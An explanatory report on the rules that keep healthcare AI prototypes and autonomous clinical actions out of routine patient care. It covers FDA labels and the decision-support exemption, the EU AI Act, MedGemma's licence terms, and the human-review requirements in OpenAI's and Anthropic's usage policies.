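# Restricting research prototypes and autonomous clinical actions from production use in healthcare AI

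## What is restricted, and the main ways of restricting it

Artificial intelligence in healthcare includes software that reads scans, summarises patients' notes, suggests diagnoses and recommends treatment. Some of it is already in daily use. Much of it exists only as research prototypes, which are systems built for study that have been neither shown to be fit nor authorised for ordinary patient care. Developers, hospitals, regulators and lawmakers try to keep prototypes out of production use, meaning use in ordinary care, where the output can affect patients outside a study. They also restrict autonomous clinical action, meaning a diagnosis, prescription, referral or similar step that takes effect without a clinician approving that case first.

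Restrictions on research prototypes and restrictions on autonomous clinical actions address different concerns. Hospitals keep a prototype away from patients because nobody yet knows how often it is wrong. Requiring a clinician's approval can make sense even for a system with a low and well-measured error rate, because a doctor may catch some of the remaining errors, or because somebody has to be responsible for the decision. People often confuse the two restrictions, partly because one document may contain both. For example, a developer's terms may forbid clinical use of a model and also require a clinician to review its output.

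### One dosing tool, from research code to unsigned order

A dosing tool, for example, reads a patient's record (age, weight, kidney function, other medicines) and proposes a dose of a drug. It starts as research code. At this stage, its developers run it on old records with the names removed and compare its doses with the ones doctors chose, so a bad answer harms nobody.

Next, a hospital runs a silent trial, which some hospitals require before they approve a tool. It connects the tool to live records but hides the output from staff. Researchers can then count the mistakes the tool makes on real ward data, which includes missing lab values and mistyped weights, while doctors prescribe as before.

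If the results are good, the hospital may let the dose appear on the doctor's screen as a draft order. The doctor can then sign, change or delete the order, and nothing reaches the pharmacy without a signature. This is called prior review. Outside a study, it counts as production use even with a signature, because the patient's treatment now depends partly on the tool. Finally, the hospital might let the tool send the order itself. A doctor may still check a sample of the orders the following week, after the patients have taken the pills, which is called retrospective review.

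Showing the draft to doctors and dropping the signature call for different evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool proposes a harmful dose in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and doctors who check the drafts catch 15 of those. Then 5 patients in 1,000 get a harmful dose with the signature, and 20 do without it. A silent trial can measure the 20 but not the 15, because no doctor in a silent trial sees a draft. If doctors catch only 2, the signature takes up a lot of their time and adds little safety. Doctors may also change good doses into bad ones, which could make the signed version more dangerous than the unsigned one. So a hospital that wants to drop the signature needs to know how well its own doctors review drafts, which depends on their workload as well as on the software.

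A doctor's review does not make up for missing evidence that a tool works. A busy doctor may miss a bad dose, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. Even a tool backed by good evidence may not be allowed to act without a doctor, because regulators authorise a product only for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients that its maker states. A few devices, including some retinal screening systems, are authorised to give a result without a doctor's review, but authorisation to assist doctors does not extend to replacing them.

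### The means of restriction

A label is the easiest deployment restriction to apply. The developers of the dosing tool can write "research use only" on its download page. This warns doctors but doesn't stop one who ignores the warning, unless a law enforces the restriction.

Licences and terms of use are contracts. Google, for example, attaches one to its open medical models, MedGemma. If a developer finds out that a hospital has broken the terms, it can end the hospital's licence or sue. Detecting a breach is feasible when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but much harder when the hospital has downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers.

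Medical device law applies mainly to the company that makes the device. If the dosing tool counts as a medical device, its maker generally needs a regulator's permission before selling it for patient care, and must supply the evidence the regulator requires for the stated use.

Professional licensing law applies to people, and a computer program holds no licence. American states reserve prescribing for doctors and certain other licensed professionals, so an order with no licensed person behind it would conflict with state law even if the federal regulator had authorised the tool, unless the state changed its rules. But licensing law is a weak barrier against prototypes, because a licensed doctor who wants to consult an unreliable tool can often do so, at the risk of a malpractice suit.

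A hospital can use its purchasing rules to refuse a tool until the vendor shows results on patients like the hospital's own, or to require by contract that the vendor get the hospital's consent before switching on new functions. These rules are useful for software that device law does not cover, but they do not apply to a chatbot that a doctor opens on a private phone.

Software permissions, unlike all of these, do not rely on people obeying a rule. A hospital's record system gives each connected program an account with certain rights. With read-only access, the dosing tool can view the record but not change it. The hospital can also let the tool create drafts, which the record system holds until a clinician signs, while withholding the right to submit orders. The tool then cannot send an order unless there is a security flaw. However, an administrator can change the setting in a minute.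 Permissions also do not ensure that the doses are any good, and a doctor can still copy a bad dose by hand from a read-only screen.

### What the American research labels permit

In US law, "research use only" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. It applies to in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples from the body such as blood or tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained the term in guidance for manufacturers, *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013). A product in the laboratory research phase must carry the statement "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The manufacturer may ship it to people who are still working out which substances the test should measure, which settings to use, or how to purify a reagent. The label also suits instruments used as tools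 in other research, for example to isolate a gene linked to a disease. It does not permit anyone to diagnose a patient or manage treatment with the product.

Once a test is ready for product testing, the wording changes to "For Investigational Use Only. The performance characteristics of this product have not been established." A laboratory may then try the test on human specimens and compare it with one already in use. The laboratory may not use the result as a diagnosis unless an established test or procedure confirms it.

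For studies that go further than this, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* requires a label that applies to medical devices in general: "CAUTION—Investigational device. Limited by Federal (or United States) law to investigational use." This label does allow use on patients, but only within a study and under certain conditions. An ethics board must approve the study, and the investigators must normally obtain each subject's informed consent. The sponsor must monitor the study and keep records, and may not promote the device, describe it as safe or effective for the purpose under study, or charge more than it costs to develop, make and handle. If the device poses a significant risk, the FDA must also approve the study. Significant-risk devices include those that are of substantial importance in treating disease and could seriously harm a subject, so a tool that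 sets doses of a dangerous drug would probably qualify.

The dosing tool analyses records, not samples, so neither of the two in vitro labels applies to it, even if its download page carries one. For the research code, the closest provision is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical devices for use in teaching, law enforcement, research, and analysis* (2013), which exempts prescription devices from having to carry adequate directions for use when they are held by people doing "research not involving clinical use". If the tool is a device and a study lets it influence real doses, the investigational rules apply. The silent trial is harder to classify. The investigational rules define a subject as a person who takes part in an investigation, including someone on whom, or on whose specimen, investigators use the device. Software that reads a record and shows nobody the result is not obviously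 being used "on" the patient.

Labelling a product for research use is not enough to exempt it. The FDA issued the 2013 guidance because some products with research labels had been used in clinical diagnosis, despite unproven performance and inadequate manufacturing controls. The agency infers the maker's "objective intent" from all the circumstances of the sale. Evidence against the label includes performance claims that suggest a clinical use, routine sales calls to clinical laboratories that do no research, and help with validating the product for diagnosis. Some makers have their customers certify that they will not use the product on patients, but the FDA treats the certificate as one factor among others, and it does not relieve the maker of responsibility. If the label is false and no other exemption or authorisation covers the product, the product is legally misbranded and adulterated.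 The guidance covers only in vitro diagnostics, but intended use matters throughout US device law, so a company that sold a "research only" dosing tool to hospital pharmacies with no research programme could expect similar treatment.

### When a doctor's review takes software out of device law

Some software for clinicians needs no research label, because it is not legally a device at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The maker of such software does not have to show the FDA any evidence before selling it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, sets out how it reads the test. The software must meet all four criteria:

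1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from sensors such as ECG leads.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

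A dosing tool that uses a single laboratory blood glucose result can meet the data criterion. A tool that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor does not meet it, because the FDA regards such repeated measurements as a pattern.

The criterion on recommendations is harder for a dosing tool to meet. The FDA reads it to exclude software that gives a specific treatment output or directive, or that aims to replace or direct the professional's judgement. A tool that lists several suitable doses in order of preference should pass, but one that gives a single dose may not. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic for the doctor to consider. It is unclear how much this policy helps dosing tools, because competent doctors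 can often defend different doses.

So that doctors can independently review a program's output, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it was developed on, and report how it performed in validation studies. The output should also identify missing or unusual data in the patient's record. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, doctors cannot independently review its advice because they cannot see which inputs it used, how the cases were distributed, or which variables drove the recommendation.

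Software for urgent decisions also fails, on the reasoning that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything and that automation bias grows under time pressure. For example, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can stay outside device law, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA moved the point about urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The FDA again did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical. This matters a great deal for dosing tools, because a lot of hospital prescribing is more urgent than a blood pressure pill that can wait until the afternoon but less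 urgent than an infusion in intensive care.

The exemption cannot cover a tool that sends orders without a clinician's signature. Such a tool makes no recommendation to a professional, and nobody is left to review the basis for the order before the patient gets the drug. In the United States, switching from drafting orders to sending them can therefore turn unregulated software into a medical device, even if the dosing algorithm does not change.

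This arrangement accepts a doctor's opportunity to review in place of evidence that a regulator has examined. There is some case for this, since doctors have long used textbooks and dosing tables that no regulator approved, and a program that shows its sources and reasoning is fairly similar. The test's weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends and discloses. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but the criteria do not require anyone to measure how often doctors read the explanation or catch a wrong dose.

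### The European research exemption and oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that imposes duties on AI systems according to their risk, exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Article 2(6)). It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). According to recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act.

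A university group that runs its dosing code on old records, purely to study it, is exempt under Article 2(6). A company that builds the same code in order to sell it can hardly claim a sole purpose of research, but Article 2(8) covers its development work until launch. Neither exemption covers a tool whose drafts doctors sign in ordinary care. Silent trials are again hard to classify, because they use live data in a real hospital but do not affect treatment. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, describes the line between laboratory research and real-world deployment as blurred and lists silent data capture on site among the hypothetical ways a developer might exploit it.

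Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, and software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it in use can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each dose in advance. On its terms alone, a hospital might comply even if the system issued orders that no clinician had signed, provided that competent staff watched it and could step in. Under the American exemption, a clinician's ability to review each recommendation helps take software out of device law, whereas in Europe oversight is an extra duty on software that device law already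 covers.

The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among these products and says the original date was 2 August 2027. For stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, the rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, introduced the delay. Lawmakers adopted it partly because the technical standards were late.

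The amendments may also narrow the duty before it starts. The European Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, it can limit for products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. Separately, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify the medical device rules, would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section, and Article 14 is not one of them, so the oversight of a dosing tool would be left largely to device law.

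## MedGemma: open medical models released with limits on clinical use

MedGemma is a family of AI models that Google trained on medical text and images and offers as a free download. A hospital or start-up can run the models on its own computers, train them further on its own data and build products on them if it accepts a contract that limits their use.

Google released the first MedGemma models in May 2025. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced an update in January 2026 with better support for medical imaging. A second generation followed on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for building clinical tools on servers or offline devices. According to *MedGemma 2*, an entry in Toolome's directory of AI tools for biology, the model can now call other software to retrieve patients'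 records, write code for clinical calculations and cite sources for its answers.

### How Google labels the models

Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the first MedGemma models as a starting point for developers. It says their outputs are "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis", decisions about managing patients, or treatment recommendations, and that developers should treat every output as preliminary and verify it independently. Google's *MedGemma*, an overview of versions 1 and 1.5, adds that the models are not "yet clinical-grade" at interpreting images and will probably need further training.

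The scores on the model card support this caution. In one test, the models graded diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale from photographs of the retina. The smaller MedGemma model was right 65% of the time, far better than the 14% of the general-purpose Google model it was built from, but still wrong on about one photograph in three. On questions about patients' records, it scored slightly lower than the general model (67.6 against 70.9). InfoQ's *Google Releases MedGemma* (2025) reported that an early tester gave the smaller model a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and the model described it as normal. One X-ray is almost no evidence of the error rate, but a miss like this could do real harm in a clinic with no radiologist.

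According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the small second-generation MedGemma model answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. MedQA uses medical exam questions, which come with the relevant facts already picked out, so a hospital cannot infer from the score how the model would handle its own messy records. Google also warns on the first model card that a large model may have seen test material during training, which would inflate its results, and advises developers to validate the model on data that is not public.

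These limits do not ban clinical use. In the overview, Google tells developers that they may pursue any use that complies with its terms, and that they should validate their adapted model before deploying it in production. Google also lists projects built on its health models under the heading *Real-world clinical applications*. One uses MedGemma to expand access to eye care in India, and another runs it offline for health workers in rural Uganda. The list is consistent with the label, because the label describes the model as downloaded and these teams may have adapted and tested it extensively. But the list doesn't include test results or regulatory status for any project.

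Nobody checks who downloads the models. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, users need an account but no medical licence, hospital post or research plan. Google asks them to log in, review the terms and click to accept them. According to the page, "Requests are processed immediately."

### What the terms require

The contract that users accept by clicking is Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which covers MedGemma and the company's other open health models. In July 2026 the terms were still dated 15 November 2024. Toolome checked MedGemma 2's licence when the model came out and found that it was covered by terms of the same name. Google therefore wrote the contract before it had released any MedGemma model, including any that can search a hospital's records.

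MedGemma's terms define "Clinical Use" as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, including in a research study. If a company trained MedGemma to flag tuberculosis on chest X-rays and sold the resulting tool to clinics, the clinics' use would fall under this definition, and so would a trial in which the tool's answers affected treatment. No clause forbids clinical use as such. The phrase appears in only one other place, the definition of the regulatory authorisations that a developer might need.

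Instead, anyone who copies or distributes the models "must, when applicable, seek" authorisation from the relevant health regulator. The developer has to work out whether authorisation is required and, if it is, apply, pay and produce the evidence. In the United States, the X-ray company would need authorisation because its tool processes images, but the developer of a text-only dosing tool that qualified for the decision support exemption would not.

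The clause says "seek" rather than "obtain", so on a literal reading, a company that has applied and is still waiting for an answer complies. But a separate clause bans any use that violates applicable law, so a company that sold an unauthorised device in the meantime would still break the contract. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* interprets the licence as requiring device approval for any direct use in diagnosis or treatment, which is accurate only where local law requires approval. Where device law is weak, the contract adds very little to it.

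The company must also write Google's use restrictions into its contract with the clinics as an enforceable provision, give the clinics a copy of Google's terms, and mark the files it has changed. If it hands over the model instead of running it as an online service, it must include a text file with a set notice. A repository on Hugging Face, for example, carries the required sentence in its *Gemma3 / Notice* file. These duties also cover models trained to imitate MedGemma, even those trained only on synthetic data that MedGemma produced. They do not cover the text that MedGemma writes about a particular patient, for which the user is solely responsible.

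Another clause forbids any use that could lead a regulator to deem Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. Google is trying to leave a manufacturer's legal duties to someone else. The X-ray company should be safe if it sells the tool under its own name and states the intended use itself. A clinic that ran the unmodified download on patients and advertised it as Google's tuberculosis detector would be more likely to breach the clause, since a regulator might well consider Google the manufacturer. The model card probably helps Google too, because its stated intended use does not include guiding care directly. This may be partly why the card is so much more cautious than the list of clinical applications.

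The terms also incorporate Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids users to practise medicine without a licence. This policy is the only part of the contract that comes close to restricting autonomous clinical action. One item bars "automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being", giving healthcare as an example. But Google lists this item under content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so it is unclear whether the policy bans every automated medical decision or only deceptive ones. On the broad reading, a company would breach the policy by using MedGemma to diagnose without a doctor's review, even if a regulator had authorised the product to do so. On the narrow reading, the policy leaves the matter to the regulator. Neither the terms nor the policy defines "automated decisions" or requires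 a clinician to approve each output. Google's *Frequently asked questions* advises, but does not require, developers to keep a human in the loop to catch biased outputs.

Under the contract, as far as the law allows, Google provides the models "as is", excludes its own liability, and requires the developer to cover Google's legal costs and damages if a patient or anyone else is injured as a result of the developer's use.

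Google can restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It can also terminate the agreement if the developer breaches it, or if Google reasonably determines that a regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer because of what the developer is doing. The developer must then stop using the models and delete every copy, including its own modified versions. A hospital could therefore lose a tool it depends on because of how a regulator might view Google, even if the hospital thought it had followed every rule.

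### The earlier ban on MedLM

Google placed stricter limits on MedLM, an earlier family of medical language models that it released in December 2023 and ran on its own cloud service. According to the *MedLM* model card, last updated in February 2024, customers could not use the models for any diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, in direct patient care, or in any way that required clearance from a device regulator. Google's examples of forbidden uses included an alert for sepsis and a list of follow-up options based on a patient's mammography report.

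Customers could use MedLM to answer clinicians' questions for educational purposes and to draft summaries of existing notes, but a professional had to check the drafts. This ban still left the line between permitted and prohibited uses unclear, because the permitted drafts included after-visit summaries. Patients take these home, and a wrong dose in one could hurt someone if the clinician missed it.

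Google also controlled access to MedLM far more tightly. Only approved customers in the United States could use it, and they had to request access through their Google account team and talk to the product team before starting production use. The card does not list any evidence customers had to provide in that conversation, but Google at least knew who they were and what they planned. Since the models ran on Google's servers, the company could also withhold a response when its filters detected a violation.

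With MedGemma, Google loosened both the rule and its control over users, and there are decent reasons for this. Under the MedLM ban, a company could not build a diagnostic device on the model, however good its trial results. Under the MedGemma terms, the same company can apply to a regulator for authorization. Google also recommends that makers of regulated devices run the open models themselves, because such products need strict control over changes. An update to a model on someone else's server could alter a device after the regulator has assessed it. A downloaded copy stays the same until the company changes it. Local copies also suit clinics with poor internet connections and hospitals that do not want patients' data to leave the building.

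### What Google can enforce

These advantages make the contract hard to enforce. If the X-ray company bypassed the regulator, Google would probably not notice. Users can run the models without data leaving their own systems, and Google states that it does not access or log patient information even when customers run the models on its cloud. The terms give Google no right to audit users and do not require users to register or report what they build. Google would have to learn of a breach from an advertisement, a published paper, a complaint or a regulator's inquiry.

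Once Google knew, it could close the company's cloud service, block the company's account from the official download page, or ask other websites to take down the company's version. None of these steps would disable a copy on a clinic's own disconnected computer, and Google couldn't use its right to restrict use remotely because it has no connection to the machine. Such copies are also easy to keep, because a compressed version of the smaller first-generation model needs only about 3.4 gigabytes of memory to load, according to Google, and many ordinary laptops have that much.

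Google would have to rely on the company to delete these copies or go to court in California, where the terms require all disputes to be heard. A lawsuit is a credible threat to an American company with assets and a reputation, but much less so to an anonymous user or a small clinic abroad. Google might also find it hard to prove a financial loss, since it gives the models away, although it could still ask a court to order the user to stop. The terms let Google wait without losing its right to act later. They do not require it to publish what it does about breaches, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it acts.

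Third-party copies weaken the click-through further. *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, the page for a copy re-uploaded to Hugging Face by the user astroaaa, lists Google's licence but lacks the acceptance notice shown on the official page, so someone who gets the model there may never click to accept the terms. The terms treat use of the model as acceptance, but a court might hesitate to bind someone who had never seen them. Google itself directs developers to other distributors, including Ollama, a program for running models locally, and Unsloth, which offers compressed versions.

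Some people who share the models add their own restrictions, which Google allows if they do not conflict with its terms. On the hosting service Replicate, seeghost1019's *MedGemma 4B IT (Non-Clinical Use Only)* passes on Google's terms and also forbids diagnosis, treatment planning and any support for real patient care. Whether clinical development is allowed therefore depends on which website the same model comes from. The stricter terms may be slightly easier to enforce on Replicate, which could shut off access, but users can download the official version instead.

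Developers can also lawfully avoid the terms by using Gemma 4, the general-purpose model from which Google built MedGemma 2. Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no special conditions for medicine. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for identifying rare diseases that runs on Gemma 4 and has a component called "Diagnostician". The system's developers did not need to accept the health terms, but they gave up whatever MedGemma's extra medical training would have added, which may be a lot for some tasks.

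Other makers of medical models attach fewer conditions than Google. Toolome lists Lingshu and Merlin as having permissive licences that allow commercial use. Lingshu is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that answer questions about medical images and write reports, and Merlin is a Stanford model for abdominal CT scans. A company that built its X-ray tool on Lingshu would not be bound by Google's terms. It would still need authorisation to sell the tool in the United States, because device law applies to the finished product whichever model it uses.

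## OpenAI and Anthropic: terms that require human review of medical decisions

Many medical apps and hospital tools run on general-purpose AI models that their developers rent from companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies' usage policies require a human to take part in certain medical decisions. Because the models run on the companies' servers, OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a customer who breaks these policies, whereas Google cannot cut off someone who has downloaded MedGemma.

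### OpenAI's wording from January 2025 to November 2026

When OpenAI revised its rules on 29 January 2025, it had separate policies for all users, for ChatGPT and for developers. According to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, a repost of a Verge article, the ChatGPT policy in force until October 2025 prohibited users from giving others "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the user disclosed the AI's help and its possible limitations. This rule may be older than January 2025, because the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records only that OpenAI clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws" in that revision.

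On 29 October 2025 OpenAI merged the policies into one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned giving people individual medical, legal or other advice that only a licence holder may give, unless a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement". The change from "qualified" to "licensed" made the rule stricter, but "appropriate involvement" is vaguer than the earlier "review". A start-up might argue that a doctor who wrote its app's questions but never saw an answer was appropriately involved. The new rule also dropped the duty to disclose the use of AI. A separate item banned the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed medicine among those areas.

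OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed and denied that it would stop discussing health, as some people had inferred from the October text, The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported. This is consistent with the text, because a usage policy sets rules for customers. To change ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI would have to change the model, its instructions or its filters.

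OpenAI published the current version of its usage policies on 21 October 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. In July, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, still recorded the older wording about "decisions". The ban now covers "high-stakes actions", which include "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The advice rule now applies to anyone "building or offering AI tools" that advise others, so it clearly does not cover a person who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change on high-stakes uses as a clarification.

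### Agents that act in a health record

The word "actions" matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent with access to a hospital's records might order a blood test, send a prescription to a pharmacy or ask an insurer to pay for a scan. If the agent enters the wrong diagnosis on the insurer's form, the insurer may refuse to pay and the patient may wait weeks. The new wording requires a human to review the form if the scan matters to the patient's health, because the form is a "submission". Under the old wording, a hospital could argue that the agent made no decision, because a doctor had already chosen the scan.

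The dosing tool from the first section complies if it drafts an order for a doctor to sign. If it sends the order itself, it probably breaks the rule, but OpenAI does not specify when the human review must happen. A hospital might claim that a pharmacist's evening check of the day's orders counts as review, even though some patients will have taken the drug by then. That reading is a stretch, but the text does not rule it out. The rule also does not require the reviewer to be a clinician.

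OpenAI may grant a partner an exception after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It does not list any trial result or error rate that would qualify a partner, and its only example concerns national security and law enforcement. The policy makes no general exception for products that a medical regulator has authorised to act alone, so a company with such a product would also have to ask OpenAI for one.

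### Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about who must review what, and when. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to "High-risk AI Recommendations" in 11 areas, three of which concern healthcare directly:

- **Medical:** diagnosing a condition, recommending or adjusting a treatment or dose, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results for purposes such as triage or diagnosis.
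- **Healthcare access:** setting priority on a waiting list, or determining who is eligible for a treatment or should stop receiving it.
- **Insurance:** deciding claims, coverage and whether care is medically necessary.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" each recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to implement a decision, so the evening pharmacist's review would come too late. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to evaluate the output, the authority to change it, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer also remains responsible for the output's accuracy. Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", so it is unclear whether a doctor who looks at and signs 200 drafts an hour would meet the requirement.

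The customer must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI helped produce it. The customer does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

These duties cover people who use Anthropic's own apps, developers who build on its models, customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud, and the end users of products that contain it. The 2026 text seems to cover more hospital software. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update*, which explained the 2025 version, limited the high-risk duties to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the duties themselves unchanged, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications. Still, a hospital whose doctors use Claude to propose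 doses may now have to tell its patients that they do. The policy exempts "internal drafting", but that is a weak defence if the doctor signs the proposed dose unchanged.

Anthropic also exempts general health information, explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has given, and "carrying out a decision a person has already made". A Claude agent that requests a scan that a doctor has chosen might therefore need no further review, while OpenAI's rule would probably require it. Anthropic still holds the customer responsible for what the agent does. Cornelißen points out that a company cannot excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

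Insurers get a further exception. Where the law permits, a Claude-based system can approve payment without human review for care that a clinician has ordered, but a person must review any refusal or partial approval. This makes sense because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

For machines that act on the body, such as a drug pump, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the machine and stop it at any time. The pump must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and something other than the model must enforce the dose limits. These rules apply when the machine acts without human approval, so Anthropic seems to accept supervision in place of prior review. But it also lists dose changes among the medical recommendations that a person must review first. A pump that adjusts a drug every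 few minutes could hardly wait for approval of each change, and Anthropic does not explain which rule prevails.

### The companies' own health products

Both companies also offer health products directly to the public. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, discusses ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's equivalent, which can draw on a user's health records. No clinician reviews the answers in real time. If a start-up used Claude to interpret customers' blood tests and suggest diagnoses, Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to check every answer before the customer saw it.

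The two positions are legally compatible because the policies bind customers, not the companies that wrote them. Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs", and OpenAI's lists things that "you" may not do. The companies can also say that their products provide information and leave diagnosis to doctors. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to a lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice by saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, diagnosis or treatment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*. The plaintiff's lawyers want damages and stronger safeguards on medical advice.

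General information is hard to separate from advice once a product has a user's records. Explaining what potassium does in the body is general information, but telling a user that their own potassium is high, and that one of their pills may be the cause, is very close to interpreting a test result. Anthropic exempts general information only if the answer does not apply it "to the individual's circumstances", and getting answers about their own circumstances is much of the reason users connect their records.

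A better defence is that the companies know their own products and have tested them. Epstein Becker Green report that OpenAI worked with more than 260 doctors in 60 countries, who reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs during development. This testing is substantial, but it is evidence of how the system performs in general, while the policies require customers to have someone review each case. A start-up that hired just as many doctors to test its app would still need a human reviewer. If OpenAI and Anthropic think testing can replace case-by-case review in their own products, they have a reason to let customers qualify for the same exemption, but neither policy sets out a way to do so.

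### Monitoring, suspension and hospital contracts

Until October 2022, developers had to submit each app to OpenAI and wait for approval, and until that November they had to register their apps. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the company replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. It can now withdraw access from customers who break the rules, and they can appeal.

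Anthropic also monitors use. Its latest policy lets it suspend customers if it suspects a violation, whereas it previously reserved the right to do so if it learned of one, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. It can also warn customers or limit their access. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the company acts against medical apps.

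There appears to be no public case of either company cutting off a medical app for lacking human review. This is only weak evidence that they never do it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which is mainly about violence, says that most enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, so a suspended start-up might be the only outsider to know. But other developers can't learn from suspensions they never hear about, so the rule probably deters fewer of them than it would if penalties were public.

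OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* sets more detailed terms for hospitals that sign up for its healthcare services. They must test the service for accuracy in their own use cases and ensure that only trained people with the necessary licences use it for healthcare work. The testing clause does not specify a minimum accuracy. OpenAI's *HIPAA Guide*, named after the American health privacy law, covers some of its other services and forbids customers from creating accounts directly on them for patients or their families.

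OpenAI's *Service terms* add conditions for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for clinical organisations. Users must verify its information and exercise independent judgement "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as ECG waveforms. These conditions closely match the American exemption for decision support software, and OpenAI probably worded them to help keep the product outside medical device law. That status depends partly on the hospital's doctors exercising independent judgement.

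### Who carries the liability

Critics argue that such terms mainly protect the AI companies. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said that OpenAI intended to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel agreed that the October 2025 text shifted liability, but he doubted it would be enough of a defence in court and said OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking the terms. The lawyers were discussing legal advice, but the same clause covered medical advice.

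The criticism is especially strong in a hospital. If a tired doctor catches only 2 of the dosing tool's 20 harmful doses, Anthropic's policy makes that doctor responsible for the other 18, although the model produced them and Anthropic knows far more about the model's weaknesses. An injured patient may still be able to sue the AI company despite its contract with the hospital, but the contract gives the company a ready argument that the hospital misused the product.

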